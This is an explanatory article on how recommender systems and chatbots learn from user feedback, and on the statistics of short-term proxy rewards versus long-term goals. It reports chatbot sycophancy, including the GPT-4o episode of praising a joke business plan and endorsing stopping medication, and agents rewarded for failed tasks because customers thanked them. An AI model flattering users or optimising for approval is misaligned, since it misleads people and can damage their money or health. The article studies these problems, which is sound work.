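# Short-term proxy rewards and long-term goals in learning from user data

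## User signals, delays and the goal behind them

Many computer systems learn from the people who use them. A recommender system, which picks the videos, songs or posts a person sees, learns from clicks and viewing time. A chatbot or coding assistant can learn from ratings, follow-up messages and accepted suggestions. These reactions arrive within seconds or days, but the companies that build the systems usually want users to be better off months later, or at least to still be using the product. Industry papers call this long-term outcome the "north star". A proxy is any measurable quantity that stands in for it.

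In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to leave her job and sell hand-painted dog bowls by monthly subscription. The plan is weak because shipping would use up the whole margin and few dog owners need a new bowl every month. The chatbot calls the idea original and tells her to trust her instincts. Delighted, she clicks the thumbs-up. She spends her savings on stock in the second month and closes the business in the sixth. The company behind the chatbot has a record of the thumbs-up but not of the closure. Even if she mentioned the closure in a later chat, nothing would link it to the chatbot's original answer.

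Something similar to the Monday evening example happened in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, cited a Reddit post reporting that ChatGPT had called a joke business idea genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode lists the same exchange, along with an answer that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

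### How a system learns from its users

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The rule by which the system chooses what to show, say or do is called the policy. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. When a system learns from user data, the policy acts, a user reacts, software turns the reaction into a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The adjusted policy is then used with users, and the process repeats.

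According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response.

A coding tool gives a simpler example. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with one key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how to reward such a model so that it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is, say, at least 25%. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25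 × 0.6 = 0.15, so suggesting is better than staying silent. At 10% the average is −0.15, so silence is better. A policy that maximizes this reward will learn the threshold without anyone programming it. Cursor's real reward is more complicated (it takes account of the size of a suggestion, for instance), but the principle is the same. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of data to learn from.

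The simple version of that reward doesn't measure whether the accepted code still works a month later. Its horizon, which is how far into the future an action's consequences count, ends when the user presses the key to accept the code.

Most chatbot training began with paid raters rather than users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the raters judge responses, often by picking the better of two. They cannot judge every response a model produces in training, so the company first trains a second model on their choices. This reward model predicts how a person would judge a new response, and its prediction serves as the reward. Learning from user feedback uses the same method, but with signals from users instead of paid raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a million exchanges from Meta's chatbot to train a reward model that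 predicts whether the user would give a response a heart.

Raters and users have different weaknesses. A rater follows written guidelines and has time to check claims, but did not ask the question and has no stake in the answer. Han and colleagues argue that raters' judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about. A user knows what she wanted, but she usually sees one answer with nothing to compare it to, and she reacts only if she feels like it. A careful rater might have noticed the shipping costs of the dog bowls. But neither waits six months before judging the answer, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who's in Charge?* that most of the preference data used to train assistants captures short-term preferences.

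User reactions also matter after training, when a company decides which version to release. The standard tool is the A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares the results. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The workshop's standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users in six months. A chatbot trained entirely on careful paid ratings could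 therefore still drift towards seeking instant approval if its makers kept releasing whichever version got the most thumbs-up ratings in a week.

### What the signals are

User reactions differ in how soon they arrive, how often they occur and how many ways they can be interpreted. Explicit ratings are scarce. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns, the developers used the thumbs buttons on some 200 turns, or 0.6%. The tone of their messages was a more frequent signal, negative in about 7% of turns and positive in 1%. Hearts on Meta's chatbot are scarcer than the thumbs ratings, at roughly one message in a thousand. For its coding agent Composer, which carries out whole tasks, Cursor tracks dissatisfied follow-ups and a slower signal, whether the agent's edits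 remain in the user's code (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

| Signal | Usual delay | How often it comes | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds | Constantly | Interest, or a misleading headline |
| Thumbs-up | Seconds to minutes | Under 1% of replies | A correct answer, or a pleasant one |
| Dissatisfied follow-up message | The next turn | Several percent of turns | A bad answer, or a new requirement |
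| Edit still in the codebase | Depends on when someone checks | For most edits, if the tool keeps track | Good code, or code nobody has reread |
| Return the following week | One to two weeks | Once per user | Usefulness, habit or lack of an alternative |
| Subscription kept | A month or more | Once per billing period | Value, or a forgotten renewal |
| Self-reported regret | Minutes to years | Only when someone asks or volunteers it | A bad choice, or hindsight |
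| Measured well-being | Weeks to months | Only in surveys | The product, or anything else in a person's life |

User signals can be hard to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel (2026)*, a paper on training conversational models in production, found that users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and save it for the final concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs therefore favours long answers over clarifying questions, even where a question would have helped. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you or good night, so the signal mixes friendliness with approval. Follow-up messages are also ambiguous. When someone replies to a pasta recipe by asking for a vegan one, the first recipe may still have been good. Nam and colleagues had to add a step to their analysis because their software kept misclassifying pasted error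 messages as anger.

The signals in the lower half of the table are closer to what a user would call a good result, but companies seldom train on them, partly because they arrive slowly. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and at that pace a reward that took six months would apply to a model almost 900 versions old. Delayed signals are also hard to trace to particular responses. A person who cancels a subscription may have read hundreds of responses first, and the cancellation does not show which ones were bad. Nam and colleagues criticize retention, the measure of whether a user is still active after a set period, for lagging and for not showing why users stay or leave. Meta's researchers checked that hearts correlated with retention, which they measured as activity 8 to 14 days after a person's first use, but they trained on the hearts. They warn that very long-term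 signals can be much harder to model.

Regret is also hard to use as a signal because someone has to ask users about it. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, surveyed 21 people after 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Including that gap in the analysis halved the effect of session length. The study was small and its participants were mostly undergraduates. If the finding holds more widely, though, platform logs lack the better predictor of regret, because they record how long sessions last but not how long people meant to stay.

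Well-being hardly moves in experiments. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, gathered evidence from seven large platforms and found that even big ranking changes typically shift broad measures like this by less than 0.05 standard deviations, a twentieth of the usual spread between people. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being between them and a group that had gone six months without the change. Feeds may still affect well-being, but these measures would give a training algorithm almost nothing to learn from, because it has to tell good actions from bad ones thousands of times. By contrast, five of the seven platforms already used surveys about single items, with questions such as "is this post worth your time?", to help rank content.

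### Three gaps between a signal and the goal

People often call a signal "short-term" when they mean that it comes too early, measures something other than the goal, or comes from a few unrepresentative users. The dog-bowl thumbs-up may have all three problems, but each needs a different fix, and waiting longer solves only the first.

The simplest of these is timing. When the woman clicked, the shop had not failed yet, so even an honest rating could not reflect the failure. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that could lead people into false beliefs, or into actions at odds with their own values, drew thumbs-up at above-average rates. The rate was well below average where people had already acted on the chatbot's words and the conversation showed the result, for instance when they regretted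 sending a message that Claude had drafted. This comparison is only suggestive, because the conversations differed in other ways and the researchers could see regret only if the user voiced it in the same chat. The passage of time also helps only if the person discovers the problem. Ratings stayed high where users had adopted a false belief, apparently without realizing it.

A signal can measure the wrong thing even when it arrives without delay. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models worked through tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that appeared to have gone well. In one setting, simulated customers asked an agent for help and could see the conversation but not the database where the agent's actions took effect. A separate model correctly read the customers' reactions, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for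 which the customer had thanked the agent. The failure was already in the database when the customer said thank you. The thanks measured how the conversation had gone, and a second thank-you a month later would have measured the same thing. Late signals can have this problem too, since a person can return to an app every week out of habit and get nothing from it.

The third gap concerns who reacts. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are mostly the very pleased and the very annoyed. They cite a deployed system, from an earlier filing on their own method, whose ratings were 34% positive although its true quality was estimated at 83%. A gap that large arises if dissatisfied users are about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. Collecting ten times as many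 ratings from the same kinds of people would make the result more precise but would not remove the bias. In tests with simulated raters, their correction reduced the error from 25–43 percentage points to 4–13, but only after they supplied outside estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond.

Ratings can also be skewed towards things other than complaints. Hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward model trained on them reflects those conversations more than, for example, requests for tax advice. Short A/B tests can be skewed too, because they can include too many of a platform's most active users and miss people who did not visit that week. A survey shown to a random sample of users largely avoids this problem if people answer it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys yield sparse data, but see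 random sampling as an advantage over clicks and ratings.

Closing the gaps mainly takes time and data. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) faced this problem at the music service Spotify, where the full reward for recommending something new could take several weeks to arrive and quicker measures reflected the goal only imperfectly. Choosing a signal is largely a choice between bias, which is error in a consistent direction, and variance, which is random error. An early signal is plentiful and lets a system learn quickly, but it can be biased, and more data will not correct the bias. A later signal is usually closer to the goal, but it is so rare and mixed with so many other influences that the system may learn very little from it.

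## Bias and variance in a reward signal

Bias and variance combine into a single measure of error, which can be used to calculate when a fast, biased signal is better than a slow, noisy one. The answer depends on the amount of data and on the task. Picking the better of two policies is easier than estimating how good either one is, and the choice is often still correct when bias makes the estimate useless.

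### Estimating the value of one policy

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, define the long-term value of a policy as the average long-term reward it would produce across users. If the reward is 1 for a user who is still active after a year and 0 for anyone else, the value V is the share of users still active. An estimate of V, written V̂, would come out slightly differently each time someone repeated the measurement on new users. Its bias is the average of those estimates minus V, and its variance is their average squared distance from their own average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, splits exactly into the two:

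E[(V̂ − V)²] = (E[V̂] − V)² + Var(V̂)

The error V̂ − V is the sum of a fixed part, E[V̂] − V, and a random part, V̂ − E[V̂], where E is the average over repetitions. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because the random part does.

Suppose that 40% of users will still be active in a year. Waiting a year and counting them gives an unbiased estimate with variance 0.24/n for n users. A prediction from first-week behaviour might have a variance of 0.04/n but be two percentage points too high on average. With 100 users, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 4.9 points for the count and 2.8 for the prediction. With 500 users, the errors are equal. With 10,000, the count is off by 0.5 points and the prediction by 2.0, nearly all of it from bias.

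Saito and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 users and 30 possible recommendations. Predicting the long-term reward from short-term ones left a large bias that more data did not remove. Methods that used only logged long-term rewards were unbiased but very noisy. A method that combined both kinds of reward had a mean squared error 36% lower than one of the long-term-only methods at 200 data points, and 71% lower than the prediction from short-term rewards at 1,000.

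A company can estimate variance from the scatter of its own results, but not bias. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, using a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term measures. The index's estimate of the treatment effect was off by about 25%. Its 95% confidence interval contained the correct value only 7% of the time, yet a test designed to catch such errors detected a problem in just 11% of the runs. The same test did catch the error in an experiment with 14 million users. Larger samples don't eliminate the problem, however. They let a company detect smaller biases, but they also narrow the confidence interval, so a smaller bias is enough to make the interval miss the correct value.

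### Choosing between policies

Suppose that the estimate for each policy contains a bias b and random noise e. The estimated difference between two policies is then:

V̂₁ − V̂₂ = (V₁ − V₂) + (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Any bias that the policies share cancels when they are compared. If a prediction is two points too high for every policy, the better one still comes out ahead. If policy 1 is better by D, the biases differ by B = b₁ − b₂, and the noise in the difference is normal with standard deviation s, the chance of choosing correctly is Φ((D + B)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More data shrinks s, which raises this chance towards 100% if D + B is positive and lowers it towards zero if D + B is negative. With enough data, a difference in bias therefore leads to the wrong choice only if it favours policy 2 by more than D.

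In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) prove that bias harms a policy that treats people differently only if it changes which action looks best for somebody. The loss is then the benefit that person misses. They tested this at *The Boston Globe*, which offered a discount to a random selection of digital subscribers. They trained one targeting policy on revenue predicted from six months of reading and payments, and another on the actual long-term results. The two performed about equally well, and the first beat a policy trained directly on short-term proxies. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from using predictions, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power.

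A nearly unbiased method can also rank proxies less accurately than a biased one. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, simulated ranking 69 candidate proxies by how strongly their effects correlate with a long-term outcome, using data modelled on 262 real experiments from a consumer platform. One method estimated this correlation with almost no bias (+0.006), while the plain correlation was too low by 0.187. But the plain correlation put 82% of pairs in the right order, against 72% for the nearly unbiased method. Ranking suffers more from noise specific to each candidate than from an error common to all of them, which doesn't change their order.

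### Proxy quality

Large platforms make thousands of launch decisions a year, so they need to know how well a signal guides decisions across a population of changes. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) measure this with what they call proxy quality, the correlation across changes between the effect measured on the proxy in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome.

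Call a change's true long-term effect L and its true effect on the proxy P. An A/B test measures P̂ = P + e, where e is random noise with an average of zero and variance v, unrelated to L and P. The noise does not alter the covariance with L, so Cov(L, P̂) = Cov(L, P), but it does widen the spread of the measurements, so Var(P̂) = Var(P) + v. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives:

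corr(L, P̂) = Cov(L, P) / √(Var(L) × (Var(P) + v)) = corr(L, P) / √(1 + v / Var(P))

The numerator is the proxy's alignment, or how closely its true effects follow the true long-term effects. It plays the role of bias here, and more data doesn't improve it. The denominator compares the noise v with Var(P), which describes how much real changes move the proxy. A metric that hardly responds to anything has a small Var(P), so noise hides its real effects. As the number of users n grows, v shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the denominator approaches 1, and quality rises towards the alignment. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. A small experiment needs a proxy that responds strongly, even if its alignment is mediocre, while a large one can use a less responsive proxy with better alignment.

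Quality also affects decisions, because it affects how often the measured proxy effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the probability that the signs match is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, which is 50% for a quality of 0, 67% for 0.5 and 100% for 1.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, provides parameters for a worked example. True effects have a variance of 1 on the proxy and 0.01 on the long-term outcome, and the two correlate at 0.8. Individual users vary much more, with variances of 25 and 16. A test compares two groups of n users, each with its own noise, so the noise variance is 50/n for the proxy and 32/n for the outcome. The long-term outcome can compete as a proxy for itself. Its alignment is 1, but its noise ratio is (32/n)/0.01 = 3,200/n, against only 50/n for the proxy:

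- Quality of the proxy: 0.8 / √(1 + 50/n)
- Quality of the long-term outcome: 1 / √(1 + 3,200/n)

| Users per group | Quality of the proxy | Quality of the outcome | Right sign with the proxy | Right sign with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 79% | 66% |
| 5,550 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 79% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 79% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 1.00 | 80% | 100% |

The lines cross where 0.64 × (1 + 3,200/n) = 1 + 50/n, which gives n = 1,998/0.36 = 5,550. The proxy is already close to its ceiling at 1,000 users, so nearly all the benefit of a larger test comes from measuring the long-term outcome more precisely.

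Chou's example assumes that every user's long-term result is in by the time of the decision. In Chen's example, customers join a test over four weeks and each result takes two more weeks, so two and a half weeks in, only a fifth of the customers enrolled so far have results. At that share, a test with 20,000 users per group in Chou's example would have only 4,000 long-term results per group. The delay would increase variance by shrinking the sample, so the long-term outcome's quality would drop from 0.93 to 0.75, below the proxy's 0.80, and the crossover would rise to about 28,300 users.

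Real long-term outcomes can be much noisier than this. In Provenzano's archive, the long-term outcome was profit over the experiment and the following four weeks. Only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects was real, which gives it a quality of about 0.32, even though the median experiment had 2.25 million customers per group. For the median proxy, 76% of the variation was real. A proxy that responsive would have higher quality than the long-term outcome if its alignment exceeded 0.37. The 10% figure is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero.

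### Combining several proxies

Tripuraneni and colleagues combine several proxies into a weighted average, with weights chosen to maximize its quality for the experiment at hand. The calculation is the same as choosing a set of investments with the best return for their risk. Two proxies that usually move together don't both get large weights, just as an investor gains little by buying two nearly identical shares. As the test's size n grows, the weights shift towards noisier but better-aligned metrics.

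Alignment is hard to measure because nobody observes true effects. An experiment measures the proxy and the long-term outcome on the same people, so if chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group, that group will have more clicks and more return visits even if the change being tested did nothing. In an artificial example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, true effects correlate at 0.2, but the noise correlates at 0.7 and has twice the variance. The raw correlation across experiments would be (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3 = 0.53. Their method estimates the shared noise within each experiment and removes it before calculating the weights.

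They evaluated the composite on 307 A/B tests of a large recommendation system, using three metrics that in-house experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. They fitted the weights on part of the tests and scored them on the rest. The composite had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for a composite built by an earlier method and 0.258, 0.174 and 0.030 for the single metrics. For the tests in which the long-term outcome moved significantly, they also calculated how often a proxy agreed with the outcome minus how often it pointed the opposite way. The composite scored 0.666 and the earlier method 0.611. The single metric that responded most often, in 37% of all tests, scored 0.222.

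The improvement is modest. By the sign formula, a proxy with a quality of 0.302 gets the sign of the true effect right about 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier composite. In many of the tests, the true effect was presumably so close to zero that its sign hardly mattered.

Provenzano questions whether removing the shared noise helps when the task is to rank proxies. Suppose proxy A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the long-term outcome and proxy B's have 0.8, while shared noise adds 1.0 to A's figure and 0.4 to B's. The raw figures, 2.0 and 1.2, are in the right order with a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the noise gives the correct figures but narrows the gap to 0.2. The uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same, so ranking the two equally reliably takes sixteen times as many experiments. In Provenzano's archive, the shared noise tended to be larger for the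 better proxies, and the methods that removed all of it ranked proxies less accurately in simulation. These results come from one platform, and removing the noise would help with enough experiments or a more precise long-term outcome. Setting the weights in a composite proxy also requires the size of each covariance, not just the order.

### Blending a proxy with the long-term outcome

Near the crossover, a company would waste information by using either signal alone. Chou's blended metric averages the two measured effects, a × proxy + (1 − a) × long-term outcome. It sets a to maximize the average long-term gain when the company launches every change whose blended result is significantly above zero. For reasonably large experiments, a close approximation to the best weights is:

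weights ∝ (Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ contains the variances and covariance of the true effects, and Ω contains those of individual users. Γ contains the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true long-term effect, and z is the threshold for significance (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test). The company then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is a regression that predicts the true long-term effect from both metrics and penalizes noisy ones. The penalty disappears as n grows, and the best predictor is then the long-term outcome itself.

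In the worked example, where the two metrics also have a covariance of 8 across users, the weight on the proxy falls from 0.93 with 1,000 users per group to 0.34 with 5,550 and 0.11 with 20,000. These weights depend on the metrics' units. The proxy's true effects are typically ten times as large as the outcome's, so even at a weight of 0.11 the proxy influences the blend slightly more than the outcome does. With 5,550 users per group, each metric alone has a quality of 0.80, and the blend has a quality of 0.84.

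The number of users at which the proxy and the outcome tie also depends on the launch rule. If a company launches every change with a positive estimate, its average gain is proportional to quality, and the tie comes at 5,550 users. If it waits for a significant result, it misses many good changes whose long-term effects are too small to detect, and the tie comes at roughly 23,000 users, according to Chou's formula for the average gain.

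Relying on the proxy alone is faster but produces more false positives. When a change has no long-term effect, a company that tests the long-term outcome launches it 5% of the time. The example's numbers imply that a company that tests only the proxy would launch it 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. Chou's simulations show the same rise. The rate rises because the change does affect the proxy, and a larger test is better at detecting that effect.

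Chou applied the method to 15 A/B tests at Netflix, with clicks as the proxy for plays. About 60% of the tested versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% did on plays. At the typical size of five million users per group, the best blend of the two measures put 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about two million users per group, the best blend was clicks alone, and at 25 million it put about 90% of the weight on plays. Using clicks alone earned more than using plays alone at every group size in the data, and the blend earned at least as much as either. Chou also concludes that companies with an excellent proxy should run more, smaller experiments, and those with a poor proxy should run fewer, larger ones.

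### From experiments to training

A training step resembles a very small experiment that compares several responses to the same prompt. In policy-gradient methods, which are common for language models, each response pushes the model's parameters in the direction that would make that response more probable, in proportion to its reward. Write the reward for response y as g(y) + b(y) + e, where g is its true long-term worth, b its bias and e random noise with an average of zero. The average update is then:

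E[reward × ∇ log π(y)] = ∇E[g] + ∇E[b]

The symbol π(y) is the probability of response y, and ∇ is the direction of steepest increase. The noise drops out of the average, although it makes each update less accurate. A bias that is the same for every response also drops out, because the system can't make all responses more likely at once. The bias that differs between responses remains, and it pushes in the same direction at every step. This matches the result for choosing between policies.

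Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when each response is simply good or bad and the reward is 0 or 1. Let J be the chance that a good response earns the reward minus the chance that a bad one does. In their model, the probability p of a bad response changes over training as:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J and the leading minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If users reward 80% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, J is 0.2, and training slowly eliminates the bad answers. If they reward 60% of blunt but correct answers and 80% of flattering but wrong ones, J is −0.2, and the wrong answers replace the correct ones. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted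 rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

Results with more realistic errors are mixed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained on the judgments of a large AI judge peaked at a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with clean rewards. With a much smaller judge, it reached only 0.704. These were single runs, and they don't show which of the judges' errors caused the gap. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier reports that training tolerates noise, arguing that the supposedly noisy data in one of those studies contained correct answers. It also points out that proposed corrections assume independent errors at a known rate. A wrong answer key breaks that assumption because it rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, so it acts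 as a bias for that question.

Noise still matters when data is scarce, as it usually is with long-term rewards. In a simulation, Saito and colleagues trained recommendation policies on logged data. At the highest noise level, a policy trained with short-term rewards to steady the updates was worth about 80% more in the long term than one trained by a comparable method that used only long-term rewards. So a short-term signal can help even a company that trains only for the long term, if the company corrects for what the signal misses.

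The comparison with experiments has limits. An A/B test measures the effect of one finished change, and random assignment links the result to that change. A cancelled subscription can't be linked to a single response in this way, so using it as the reward for every earlier response adds a lot of noise. The model of Rad and colleagues also gives all bad responses the same chance of a reward. Suppose instead that users reward good answers 70% of the time, most bad ones 20% of the time, and a rare, flattering kind of bad answer 90% of the time. J is positive on average, but the flattering kind is rewarded more often than good answers and can become more common and displace them. Finally, each update changes which responses the system gives, so an alignment measured before training may not hold afterwards.

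### When new changes differ from past ones

Proxy quality has a similar weakness even for ordinary experiments, because the formula assumes that a new change comes from the same population as past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong. Several checks on their data found no significant evidence against it, but they warn that the method may fail where conditions change quickly. If the assumption failed and the alignment in Chou's example were 0.4 for a new kind of change instead of 0.8, the crossover would fall from 5,550 users to 550. A company that kept using the proxy at 1,000 users would then have a quality of 0.39, when using the long-term outcome would have given 0.49.

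The experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe generally agreed that a prediction from short-term measures works only within one class of experiment. A prediction learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking, and it could become outdated even for notifications. At least one participant thought broader measures could carry over between classes. The two views are compatible if a proxy carries over to any change that affects users in the same way as the changes it was learned from, whatever part of the product is changed.

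Past experiments are also an unrepresentative record. Teams usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so few long-running tests show such effects. Obviously harmful changes are especially likely to be stopped early, which leaves little evidence on how well a proxy detects harm. In Provenzano's archive of 262 experiments, a few extreme results also dominated the estimates so heavily that, for the typical proxy, the archive provided only as much information as about ten equally informative experiments.

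The assumption is weakest when someone sets out to raise the proxy. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform whose past experiments show that changes which raise activity on day 7 also raise it on day 60. A team could then send every user a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up, but the old relationship would no longer predict activity on day 60, because the earlier changes had not worked by reminding people on the day of the measurement. Training on a proxy does something similar automatically, since it favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that no past experiment tested.

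## How far ahead to count rewards

The trick of notifying every user once a week works because the proxy counts only activity on day 7. The company could count activity on every day instead, but then it has to decide how many days to include and how much weight to give each. A short horizon biases the estimate of an action's effect by leaving out late consequences, while a long one increases the variance by adding noise from many days on which the action may have made no difference.

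### The discounted return

Reinforcement learning usually sets the horizon with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future reduces a reward's weight. The system learns to maximize the average of the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If every reward is 1, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. If each step is a day, a reward 100 days away has 37% of its full weight and a reward a year away has 2.6%.

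Suppose that a company stops counting after H steps. The missing rewards form a geometric series that starts at γ^H, so if no single reward exceeds R_max, the missing part is at most:

γ^H × R_max / (1 − γ)

With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible discounted total is 100. The table shows how much of that total can fall beyond each horizon, and how the variance of the sum grows with the horizon if each day's noise is independent.

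| Days counted | Largest share of the total left out | Variance of the sum, in multiples of one day's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 7 | 93% | 6.6 |
| 30 | 74% | 23 |
| 60 | 55% | 35 |
| 365 | 2.6% | 50 |

The omitted share is a worst case. Leaving out later rewards leads to a wrong choice only if the omitted rewards differ enough between actions to reverse their order. For instance, sensational videos might raise a user's daily reward by 0.1 for a week and then lower it by 0.01 on every later day because the user slowly loses interest. The discounted gain is 0.68 and the discounted loss is 0.93, so the videos do harm overall. Horizons of 7 and 60 days both miss this, because the company would have to count 137 days before the loss outweighed the gain.

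Whether the extra variance matters depends on how long effects last. If an action's whole effect falls within the first week, a 60-day sum contains the same effect with 5.3 times the variance, so detecting it takes 5.3 times as many users. If the action raises the reward by the same amount every day, the 60-day sum needs only about an eighth as many users as the 7-day sum. (Real noise is rarely independent, since some people are simply more active than others, and this makes the variance of long sums grow faster than in the table.)

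### Replacing later rewards with a prediction

A system can still account for rewards after the cut-off by predicting them with a value function V(s), which is the average discounted return from state s onwards under the current policy. For a recommender, the state is whatever the system knows about the user at that moment.

Temporal-difference learning trains this prediction without waiting for the full return. After each step, the algorithm compares its old prediction with the reward it has just received plus its new prediction:

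δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then moves V(s) a little in the direction of δ. For example, a user may have a predicted value of 20. Today's videos earn the maximum reward of 1 but leave the user in a state with a predicted value of 18. Then δ = 1 + 0.99 × 18 − 20 = −1.18, so today's videos count as a bad choice despite earning the maximum reward. This works only if V falls when users start to lose interest.

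An n-step return uses n real rewards and a prediction for the rest:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

As n grows, an error in V matters less and the noise in the rewards matters more. If the daily noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and V is off by 10, the typical error is 9.4 for a 7-day return and 6.0 for a 60-day return, so the longer return is better. With the same noise and V off by only 1, the errors are 1.4 and 2.4, so the shorter return is better.

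Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, turned this trade-off into a guarantee. In their analysis, learning proceeds in phases, and each phase collects n fresh sequences of rewards from every state. Write Δₜ for the largest error in V after phase t, and k for the number of real rewards in each return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a small chance of failure):

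Δₜ ≤ [(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)] × √(3 log(k/δ)/n) + γᵏΔₜ₋₁

The first term is the noise from k real rewards, and the second is what remains of the old error. With γ = 0.9, n = 3,000, δ = 0.1 and an initial error of 1, the bound after one phase is 0.95 for k = 1 and 0.79 for k = 10. The bound for k = 10 falls faster at first but levels off at 0.68. The bound for k = 1 eventually falls to 0.48 and is the lower of the two from the tenth phase on. This suggests starting with long returns and shortening them as V improves. Kearns and Singh tried such a schedule on a simulated problem with five states in a ring, and it beat every fixed k they tested.

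Instead of choosing one n, TD(λ) averages all the n-step returns and gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 0.9, the weights are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. Generalized advantage estimation applies the same idea to choosing actions. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it from the δ at each step:

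Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first step's δ counts, so the estimate relies heavily on V. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the full discounted return minus V(s₀). Lowering either γ or λ shortens the horizon, but a λ below 1 causes bias only if V is wrong, while a γ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted total even if V is perfect. Consistent with this, Schulman and colleagues found that λ could be much lower than γ.

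In tests of the method on simulated robots, a two-legged robot learned to run best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the effective horizon was only one to two seconds, in runs of up to 20 seconds. That was enough because a bad footstep soon causes a stumble. In general, discounting does little harm if an action's effect on rewards has faded by the effective horizon. A short horizon is much riskier when an action reduces trust in a product, because the loss may take months to show.

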